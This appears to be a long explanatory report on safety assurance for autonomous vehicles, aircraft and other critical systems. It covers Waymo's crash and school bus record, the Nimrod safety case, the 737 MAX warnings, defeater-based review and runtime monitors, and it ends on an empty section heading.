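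People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. Waymo's method ignores fault, so this death counts. After n miles, one death raises the upper bound on the death rate from 3/n to 4.74/n, and the distance needed for that bound to match the national rate from 272 million miles to 431 million. Two deaths raise them to 6.30/n and 572 million miles. The national rate is also the wrong benchmark, because it includes rural roads and motorways and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved, so the right distance could be shorter or longer.

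The three serious crashes, against an expected 58, are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since the same kinds of crash cause deaths. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is weaker evidence, because Waymo ran it itself and simulating crashes that human drivers caused cannot show what new kinds of crash the software might cause.

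Zipper's January article, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), is still correct about deaths, but the injury figures, including those IIHS published in July, make its headline hard to defend as a general statement.

More miles will help, but analysts will also need to agree on which deaths to count. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo car in the opposite lane and died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The crash happened outside the period and cities in Waymo's published data. Counting a similar crash within the data would add more than 100 million miles to the distance Waymo needs, even if its car could not have prevented the death.

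## How safety arguments and their reviews let weak evidence pass

Few developers can test a system long enough before release to prove that fatal accidents will be rare, so approval depends largely on a written argument, called a safety case, and the people who review it. Investigators have seldom examined a safety case as closely as the one for the Nimrod, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft flown by Britain's Royal Air Force. That safety case was about a year old when Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

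### The Nimrod safety case

XV230 had just refuelled in the air when fuel, probably from an overflow, reached a hot-air duct in a bay low in the fuselage and caught fire. The crew could not get to the bay, which had no fire suppression system. Manufacturers had created the danger in three stages, fitting the original duct in about 1969, an additional hot-air system in about 1979 and permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989.

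Charles Haddon-Cave published his official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. Its executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces how the aircraft's safety case missed the fire risk. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

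The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fleet had flown 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind. By the zero-event formula, that would rule out only rates above one fire per 100,000 hours. If the fleet flew 6,000 hours a year, the record would be consistent with losing an aircraft every 17 years. The aircraft had also carried the permanent refuelling equipment for only about half of the 30 years, and the RAF had used the ageing fleet more heavily since the late 1990s. Earlier warnings included a history of fuel leaks and a ruptured hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004.

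BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard, H73, was in both groups. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open.

The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully. It accepted the work and later rated the outstanding hazards itself, classifying H73 as "tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader told the inquest that the analysis had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

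QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the crucial meeting and approved BAE Systems' work on the Nimrod safety case without having read any of the company's reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

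Three organisations nominally checked the aircraft, but their checks were no more independent than two safety functions that use the same camera. The ministry relied on BAE Systems and QinetiQ, and QinetiQ relied on what BAE Systems presented. All three also believed the aircraft was already safe, which gave them a reason not to look harder.

The assurance met the four conditions for overconfidence used for the other accidents. The ministry relied on a hazard rating, the rating was wrong, nobody had properly assessed the hazard behind it, and that hazard killed the crew. Haddon-Cave blamed the ministry's structure, culture and procedures, which years of cuts and reorganisation had weakened. He rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety".

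### Confirmation bias in authors and reviewers

Haddon-Cave found similar weaknesses in military safety cases generally. They were written to show that equipment was safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. Several years earlier, a former railway inspector had likewise told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that audits tended to "chase paper trails".

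Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, giving front-line staff a major role and writing them in-house. Writing them in-house may bring in more practical knowledge, but it does not remove the bias, because the ministry's own team rated H73 "tolerable". His criticisms have reached other industries. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has an appendix on the shortcomings and traps of the Nimrod safety case.

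Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, doubts that regulators should rely on safety cases at all. She argued this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her argument in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. People tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and whoever writes a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe. Reviewers have the same bias. Assessing a different argument for every product also takes more expertise than regulators can realistically have. Leveson considers prescriptive rules based on what has gone wrong in the past more effective.

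Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a consultant, called this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous anyway and British regulators required safety cases there partly in response to a disaster.

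The argument about bias is stronger, but it applies to prescriptive rules as well. FAA rules, for example, did not make Boeing test its assumption about how pilots would react. Rules based on past accidents are likely to miss new kinds of failure, such as software that discards a pedestrian's tracking history. A participant in the same mailing-list discussion identified one scientific disagreement between the two sides, over whether writing out the argument makes confirmation bias worse. He said that all safety assurance needs strong review, but he understood Leveson to think that strict rules reduce the effort this review takes.

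### Checks that cannot fail

Some safety work would produce the same reassuring result whether or not the system was dangerous. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance. The paper reports finding it in both past accidents and everyday safety work.

A calculation with invented figures shows why such an activity should not raise anyone's confidence. Suppose that 10% of the systems submitted for review are dangerous. A searching review approves 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the dangerous ones. The chance that an approved system is dangerous is:

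(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

A superficial review approves 95% of both kinds, so the chance stays at 10%. Someone who sees only the signature on an approval cannot tell which review produced it. QinetiQ's approval was close to superficial, because its adviser had not read the reports and so could not respond to what was in them.

Reviewers can also look for known errors of reasoning. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) sorted defeaters into seven categories in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, drawing on publications from 2004 to 2024 and their own work on small drones. For one category, logical fallacies, they adopted an earlier classification. The table pairs some of their drone examples with reasoning from the accidents and disputes described above.

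| Fallacy | Drone example | Comparable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing from ignorance | The battery has never had a fault, so it is healthy | The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, so it was safe |
| Division | The drone flew successfully, so every part works | The Therac-20 was safe, so its software was safe |
| Faulty analogy | A fixed-wing drone completed the mission, so a four-rotor one will | Pilots coped with a moving stabiliser in a quiet cockpit, so they would cope with MCAS |
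| Pseudo-precision | Forecast gusts of 17.9 m/s are within the 18 m/s limit | The Therac-25's computer would select the wrong mode with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Omission of key evidence | The wind is below the limit now (but it may be gusty) | Autosteer cut crashes by 40% (but many of the earlier miles were missing) |

If a drone flies 100 times without a failure, that shows with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3% of flights. This is real evidence, but not enough to call the drone safe. Gohar and colleagues give "flown successfully in the last 100 flights" as an example of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that past random events affect future ones. That label needs some care, because the mistake would be to overstate what the past flights show, not to treat them as evidence.

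The taxonomy is based on only six safety arguments from 10 papers, because companies publish few safety cases. Reviewers can use it as a reminder of what to look for, but it does not show how common each error is.

### Searching for defeaters

The usual remedy for confirmation bias is to have people argue against the safety case. They look for defeaters, which are doubts about a claim, often phrased with "unless". For example, a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. The safety case's author then has to answer each defeater with evidence, change the design or admit that the doubt remains.

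In eliminative argumentation, confidence grows as people identify reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and eliminate them. Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, combines this method with a conventional argument. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes the three perspectives from which an Assurance 2.0 analyst examines the case. From the positive perspective, the analyst sets out the argument that the system is safe. From the negative perspective, the analyst raises defeaters and tries to resolve them. From the residual perspective, the analyst lists the defeaters left over, which someone must explicitly accept before the case is complete.

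Here is how this might work for an invented car that steers itself on motorways at up to 70 mph but may not brake for stopped vehicles. Its developer argues:

1. A driver who looks away will soon look back, because a camera triggers a warning after five seconds.
2. A driver who is watching will realise that the car may not brake, because the manual explains this.
3. A driver who realises this will brake in time, because all 20 drivers in a track test did.
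4. Therefore, the driver will intervene whenever the car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle.

Each step sounds reasonable and has some evidence behind it. A reviewer might raise these defeaters:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The camera mistakes looking at a raised phone for looking at the road | Evidence for step 1 | Detect phones, and test this in the car |
| A quick glance at the road resets the timer | Step 1 | Add up the time spent looking away |
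| Five seconds is too long | The inference from steps 1–3 to step 4 | Warn sooner and lower the top speed |
| Owners have not read the manual, or have forgotten it | Evidence for step 2 | Study ordinary owners after weeks of use |
| The test drivers were expecting an obstacle | Evidence for step 3 | Repeat the test without forewarning |
| The driver is drunk or ignores the warning | Step 4 | Make the car brake for stopped vehicles itself |

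The third defeater can be checked with arithmetic. At 70 mph, or 31.3 metres per second, the car needs 70 metres to stop at 7 m/s². If a stopped vehicle becomes visible 200 metres away, the driver must start braking within the next 130 metres:

130 / 31.3 ≈ 4.2 seconds

Suppose the driver looks away just as the vehicle comes into view, gets a warning five seconds later and takes another two seconds to respond. In those seven seconds the car travels 219 metres, so it hits the vehicle before the driver brakes. The conclusion would be false even if the camera worked perfectly and every driver obeyed it.

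If the warning came after two seconds, the driver would brake after four, with almost no margin. Also limiting the car to 60 mph would raise the time available to 5.5 seconds and the margin to 1.5 seconds. The developer could then defend a narrower claim, that a driver who obeys the warnings can stop in time at up to 60 mph where the road is visible for 200 metres. That claim would still depend on better tests of how owners behave, and it would not cover drunk drivers. The developer would have to change the car to deal with them, because further arguments about how drivers behave would not resolve the problem.

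This search has no natural end, and practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that they lacked a rule for when to stop. Rare situations make that decision harder. On a web page hosted by SRI, the research institute where he worked, Rushby mentions hearing of a set of test scenarios for accidents involving pedestrians. Just 26 scenarios were enough to represent 50% of these accidents, but representing the rest took 5,287.

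### The dispute over numerical confidence

A decision-maker who receives a safety case with dozens of claims will want to know how confident to be in it overall. Several methods estimate this by assigning a number to each piece of evidence and combining the numbers into one for the top claim. Some use Bayesian networks, which apply the laws of probability to the links between claims. Others also track how much is unknown.

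Suppose a case depends on 10 claims and its authors are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 10 are true is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The chance that all the claims are true is 95% if the same mistake would make them all false together, but 50% if any errors would fall on different claims. People who report a single figure may have no evidence about which case is closer to the truth, even though the figure depends on it.

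Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples behind several of these quantitative methods. They had little success and found some of the results implausible. Diemert and colleagues quote the pair's conclusion that the methods "require further validation" before anyone uses them to help decide whether to field a critical system. The practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed also preferred qualitative methods.

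Eliminative argumentation has a simpler measure, the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. In the driving example, fixing the camera, the timer and the warning would give 3|6. This measure is easy to understand but easy to inflate. An author who adds 94 trivial defeaters and answers them all can report 97|100 while the three serious ones remain unresolved. The Nimrod's crew died because of a single hazard, H73, on a long list.

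People also disagree about whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence at all. Some think it only restores the confidence they had before anyone raised the doubt, while others think finding and answering the doubt deserves some credit. The second view is reasonable if the search had a real chance of finding a fatal flaw, but not if the people searching picked doubts they already knew how to answer.

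On his SRI page, Rushby defends a limited use of numbers. He would judge the reasoning by logic, so each step either follows or doesn't, and assign degrees of confidence only to the evidence. Overall confidence matters to him because it determines how much further use a failure-free record can justify, as in the earlier calculation for test flights.

That is a good reason to want a number, but it also makes an inflated number more dangerous. If the assessors' initial confidence is unfounded, so is any forecast based on it. Rushby thinks developers of self-driving cars have so far relied on accumulated miles without prior assurance of this kind, and he calls his own proposal for providing it highly speculative.

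### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people, with an average of 16 years' experience in assurance, about their work with safety cases. All of them had used some form of peer or independent review, 12 had used defeaters and nine checklists. Only five described going through an argument step by step to see whether each conclusion followed. Twelve said that they or their organisations wrote safety cases to comply with a standard, regulation or contract, though some had come to value them for other reasons.

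One participant's company had written a safety case for every release of its product. When it first searched for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had missed, about 12 of which were hard to fix. This is the study's best evidence that searching for defeaters can find problems that ordinary review misses. But it is one person's recollection, and it does not show that any of those problems would have hurt someone. The researchers also recruited participants from their own professional networks, who may be more interested in such methods than most engineers.

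A defeater search can also become a formality if nobody records who did it or why they dismissed a doubt. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater. Drawing on 46 papers and their own experience, the team lists 16 things to document, including who found the defeater and what expertise they had, which version of the system it applies to, what risk remains after the fix, and what should prompt another review. A card for H73 would have had to include the ministry's reason for considering the risk tolerable, which a reviewer could have challenged. The team has tried the cards on two systems but has not yet tested whether they help people find more problems.

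Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, found very little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money and effort. The main study relied on published literature and practitioners' accounts of their own work, and accounts of large projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Their verdict carries some weight because all three work at the University of York, where much of the method was developed.

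Better evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer would be hard to get. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, fatal accidents are too rare to compare across a few projects, and no company builds the same airliner with and without a safety case. Smaller questions are easier to test. For instance, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation people use affects the structure of their argument, though a better-structured argument does not necessarily mean a safer system.

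Habli and colleagues point out that many other safety activities are equally unproven, so the lack of evidence for safety cases does not justify replacing them. It is still a reason not to treat a completed safety case as proof of safety. Hawkins has since proposed a method that requires safety case authors to look for ways the system may be unsafe, and he expects process improvements to matter more than new notations or tools.

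### Outside review before release

An outside reviewer can ask questions that the developer failed to ask. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) urged NHTSA to make companies submit a safety self-assessment before testing automated driving systems on public roads, and to evaluate whether each plan had suitable safeguards, including adequate monitoring of the operator. It also asked Arizona to require companies to explain in an application how they would manage crashes and inattentive operators, and to have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit.

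A review would have required Uber to write a safety plan, which it did not have, and to explain how it knew that operators working alone were watching the road. This might have revealed that supervisors rarely looked at the recordings of operators. But a reviewer who accepted a written promise to monitor operators would have learned little about whether they were watching the road. To check that, the reviewer would have needed data, such as a random sample of the recordings.

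Seven years later, NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is still voluntary, which falls short of the compulsory submission and evaluation that the NTSB recommended.

American carmakers also certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can examine the basis for this afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

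NHTSA's audit will consider, among other things, how far the Cybercab's certification depended on Tesla's decision that some standards do not apply to the car. A manufacturer may have a good legal argument that a standard is irrelevant if it sets requirements for a control the car lacks, but that argument does not show whether the car achieves the standard's purpose in some other way. Opening an audit is not a finding that Tesla did anything wrong. Even a flawless certification would be limited evidence of safety, because the federal standards mainly cover equipment and crash protection, not how well software drives.

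In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval from a national authority before it can sell a car. For a fully automated vehicle, the authority also assesses the manufacturer's safety documentation. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally count as self-driving. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

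Prior approval lets someone outside the company withhold permission before anyone is at risk. It also delays useful products and doesn't guarantee safety. The FAA had to approve the 737 MAX, although it delegated much of the work to Boeing, and the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser. Self-certification gets vehicles on the road sooner, but the regulator may still be checking the evidence when passengers are already riding in them. Tesla has told NHTSA that it plans to add Cybercabs and locations gradually, so the number of people who ride in them before the audit ends will depend on how quickly Tesla expands and how quickly NHTSA finishes the audit.

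## Warnings after release and what was done with them

A system in service soon produces new evidence about its safety. The people who receive that evidence have usually already judged the system safe, and they must decide whether an unexpected report should change that judgment. In the case of the 737 MAX, there was a clear warning on the flight before the first crash.

### The flight before Lion Air 610

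On 28 October 2018, a different Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. According to the NTSB, the captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted and continued for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and the cycle repeated several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew went through three emergency checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Indonesia's final report records that a third pilot was in the cockpit, which may have helped.

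After landing, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light for the control-column feel system. The maintenance log contained no record of the stick shaker or the runaway-stabiliser procedure, and the Indonesian report lists that omission as a contributing factor. Mechanics flushed the air-data equipment, cleaned a connector, found nothing wrong in a ground test and returned the aircraft to service.

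The mechanics had a description of faulty instruments, a routine problem. Neither they nor the next crew knew that the aircraft had repeatedly pushed its own nose down until the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect a motor.

The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, did not match Boeing's assumptions. The safe landing could also be read as good news, because the procedure Boeing relied on had worked.

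### The FAA's estimate of future crashes

On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It warned crews that a false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down trim and told them to respond with the runaway-stabiliser procedure. It did not mention MCAS. The FAA judged that the directive would control the risk until Boeing changed the software, so the aircraft kept flying.

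The agency also estimated the risk using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. In simplified form, the calculation is:

Expected fatal accidents = flight hours left in the fleet's life × chance of the fault per hour × chance that the fault causes a fatal accident

After the Lion Air crash in 2018, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal accidents over its life if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. Peter DeFazio, the chair of the House committee, disclosed the estimate at a hearing in December 2019. He said it assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the FAA's directive and respond successfully within 10 seconds. Press reports put the future fleet at about 4,800 aircraft and its life at 30 to 45 years, which works out to an average of one fatal accident every two or three years.

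Fifteen crashes sounds like an obvious reason to ground an aircraft, but most of them would have been decades away, in a much larger fleet. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so the estimate implies one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 310 aircraft were in service on average in the months after the first crash. If the software change took six months, they would fly for 155 aircraft-years in the meantime:

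155 / 9,600 ≈ 0.016 expected crashes

On these assumptions, the chance of another crash before the correction was 1.6%. That figure depended heavily on the assumed 99% success rate for crews. Two crews were known to have met the fault by then, and one had crashed. If each crew had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one crash in those two encounters was 2%. The table shows how the six-month risk changes with the assumed success rate.

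| Crews that fail to recover | Expected crashes in six months | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.81 | 55% |

Two flights are far too few to show that half of all crews would fail. The directive also gave later crews information that these two had lacked, so it was reasonable to expect some improvement. But to support a claim that 99% of crews would succeed, 299 consecutive successes are needed, as in the controllability tests.

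The estimate also fitted the aircraft's record poorly. Based on deliveries, the fleet had flown roughly 150 aircraft-years before the first crash and another 110 before the second.

| Period | Expected crashes at the FAA's rate | Actual crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first crash | 0.016 | 1 |
| Between the first crash and the second | 0.011 | 1 |

The first row is somewhat unfair to the FAA, which made its estimate only because a crash had happened, and some new aircraft types will crash early by bad luck. But even a rate that gave a 5% chance of a crash in the first 150 aircraft-years would lead to about 49 crashes over the fleet's life, more than three times the FAA's estimate.

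The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure titled its discussion of the risk analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety". It blamed faulty assumptions about pilots' response times and said the FAA had missed opportunities to change course. That criticism is justified because the short-term risk could look tolerable only under an assumption about pilots that the first crash had given the FAA good reason to doubt, not because the analysis predicted 15 crashes.

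After the second 737 MAX crash, China and several other countries grounded the aircraft, but the FAA said on 12 March 2019 that it had found no basis for doing the same. It grounded the aircraft the next day, citing wreckage and satellite data that linked the two accidents. The FAA thus waited for evidence that an aircraft in service was unsafe, although Boeing had been required to show that it was safe before certification.

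### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its other side while students were getting off.

When NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, it knew of only this one media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and concludes that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

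Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces errors around school buses to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and the software wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way and needing to move.

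Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a correction in all its affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers dated 20 November, lists 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five happened after the company wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about Waymo's software updates. Waymo was still installing the software correction until 17 November, so these five violations do not prove that it failed.

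Later incidents are harder to explain away. By mid-January the total had reached 24 illegal passes of school buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January (Education Week, 2026).

One of the later incidents had a different cause from the one Waymo had corrected. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered no, and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five human drivers passed the same bus.

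### Why a correction needs its own evidence

A company that announces a correction is making a new safety claim, which can fail in several places.

| What has to be true | What was known about Waymo's correction |
|---|---|
| The engineers found the cause | They blamed the August release, but Atlanta's count of violations began in May |
| The change removes that cause | Waymo reported "successful validation" without describing it |
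| Nothing else leads to the same behaviour | In January, a car passed a bus after a remote worker's wrong answer |
| Every affected car has the change | Waymo finished installing it on 17 November |

The Atlanta count comes from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025), which reported six cases since May. Any cases before the August release must have had another cause. Waymo's correction could therefore have worked as its engineers intended without making the cars reliably remain stopped for school buses.

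Counting violations is a slow way to check. The district had recorded about 1.5 a week in the autumn, then five more between 20 November and mid-January. Without the holidays, that period contained about five school weeks, in which the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations. Five or fewer would happen by chance about a quarter of the time even if nothing had improved. By the zero-event formula, showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by 90%, to 0.15 a week, would take:

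3 / 0.15 = 20 school weeks without a violation

Staged tests would be faster. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour session, and Waymo brought two cars. This was sensible, but Waymo had already installed the correction across its fleet, and the district recorded two or three more violations after the session.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened another, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). According to the blog Bot Mutiny (2026), NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

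That finding shows that violations continued, but not that they continued at the same rate. In a hypothetical case with 20 violations in the two months before the correction and 25 in the ten months after it, most would have come after the correction even though the monthly rate fell by 75%.

### Waymo's position

Waymo says it has significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The company also supports further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

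If no violations have gone uncited, this is good evidence of improvement. There were roughly 20 school weeks between March and early November, about the number needed to show a 90% reduction in Austin, where cameras on every school bus record violations. But the improvement would not show that the November 2025 correction worked, because Waymo may have made other changes since. Incidents can also go uncited, as did the first one that Waymo linked to the fault, in September 2025.

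Waymo's refusal to restrict its service is harder to defend. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo declined, saying it believed its recent corrections were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo had at first rejected the district's view that its cars threatened students.

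Waymo told The Independent that its cars had one-twelfth as many crashes injuring pedestrians as human drivers did. If passengers switched to human-driven cars for eight hours a day, more people might be hurt. But this average is weak evidence of how safe the cars are around school buses, and Waymo could have considered a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets where buses were stopping. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo changed where or how its cars operated in June 2026 while it developed a correction for their risk of driving into closed motorway construction zones.

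### How organisations discount warnings

When a system's safety depends on people responding correctly, their mistakes are evidence about the system. The Lion Air pilots, the Tempe operator, the drivers using Autopilot and the remote worker in Michigan all made mistakes, but blaming the person closest to a warning is an easy way to dismiss it. Retraining the Michigan worker would not show how often other workers give wrong answers, or why the car, which had already stopped, acted on the wrong answer it received.

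Organisations also treat individual reports as exceptions. AECL told a hospital there had been no similar Therac-25 accidents when it already knew of one, and Army officials assumed that Israel's long Patriot running times were unusual. NHTSA handled a single report about Waymo better because it also considered the miles driven and the chance that other incidents had gone unnoticed.

Other companies acknowledged a problem but declared it solved too soon. AECL replaced switches without reproducing the fault, and crashes involving Tesla's cars continued after the Autopilot recall. Lion Air's mechanics ran a test on the ground, but it could not reveal the fault because the sensor triggered MCAS only in flight.

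### How many warnings come to nothing

These examples may make the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators work backwards from a crash, so they find the reports that preceded it and have little reason to collect similar reports that no crash followed. Nobody has counted those reports for the accidents described here, but two figures suggest that they are common. American aircraft have had at least 140 cases of sensor damage, and very few faults of that kind end in a crash. Drivers in Austin illegally pass school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News, and Waymo's two dozen violations there injured nobody.

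An airline could not operate if it grounded an aircraft indefinitely whenever two instruments disagreed. Suppose, with invented figures, that airlines receive 1,000 such reports and one of them precedes a crash. Grounding the aircraft after every report would be needless 999 times. If only 10 of the reports, including that one, also mention that the aircraft repeatedly pushed its own nose down, the chance that a report with this detail precedes a crash is one in 10 rather than one in 1,000. The Lion Air log omitted details that could have made a similar difference.

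The mechanics can therefore reasonably say that the danger was clear only in hindsight, because they had an incomplete description of a common problem. That defence is weaker for the FAA, which had a crash, a second crew's account of the same fault and an estimate that depended on almost every crew coping. Grounding the fleet would have been expensive, but the agency could first have tested ordinary airline crews in a simulator with the false sensor reading and all its alarms. A few failures among the first 20 crews would have discredited the assumption that 99% would cope.

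## Monitoring that keeps the safety case open to correction

The people who received these warnings had to work out what the warnings meant, but developers can do much of that work before release. They can treat the safety judgement as provisional, choose a measurement for each assumption behind it that would show if the assumption were false, and decide how they would respond. Some of these checks take seconds aboard the vehicle, while others need weeks of data from a whole fleet.

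### Checking assumptions while the system runs

A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether the system or its environment is still within the assumed limits. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose a set of monitors for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the sea floor. The vehicle looks for obstacles with one sonar, tracks the pipe with another and steers with a neural network. Software can prove that a mathematical model of the vehicle stays near the pipe and avoids obstacles, but the proof depends on six assumptions:

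1. The vehicle is in a position and heading that the proof covers.
2. It responds to commands as the model predicts.
3. It measures the distance to an obstacle accurately enough.
4. It measures its distance and heading relative to the pipe accurately enough.
5. It misses no obstacles.
6. It reports no obstacles that aren't there.

Assumptions 1, 2 and 4 must always hold. If the vehicle has detected no obstacle, it also matters whether it has missed one. If it has detected an obstacle, what matters is whether the obstacle is real and how far away it is. The proof therefore applies in two cases:

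(no obstacle detected, and 1, 2, 4 and 5 hold) or (obstacle detected, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 hold)

The formula printed in the paper swaps assumptions 5 and 6, which contradicts the paper's own explanation.

The vehicle cannot directly observe whether it has missed an obstacle, so each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds. Multiplying these probabilities would be wrong, because one blurred sonar image can both hide an obstacle and distort a distance measurement.

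Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, tested a simpler version with two monitors. One estimated whether the vehicle was in a state the proof covered, and the other estimated whether it was behaving as the model predicted. The team ran 194 simulated missions, in some of which a fin jammed, and 2,002 simulations of an underpowered car climbing a hill. The table gives the chance that a monitor scored a randomly chosen safe case higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, which would be 50% for guessing.

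| Monitor | Underwater vehicle | Car on a hill |
|---|---|---|
| State only | 80% | 70% |
| Behaviour only | 66% | 67% |
| Both, multiplied | 82% | 78% |
| Both, combined using data on how they fail together | 92% | 76% |

Combining the monitors helped, though for the underwater vehicle, simply multiplying their outputs barely improved on the better monitor alone. The assumptions were also worth monitoring, because when they failed, the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time and the car 18%. But some predictions were overconfident, and tuning the monitors to be more cautious made the behaviour monitor's most confident predictions for the car less cautious. The team suggests using such monitors as "an early warning rather than a final arbiter of safety".

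### Indicators for a whole fleet

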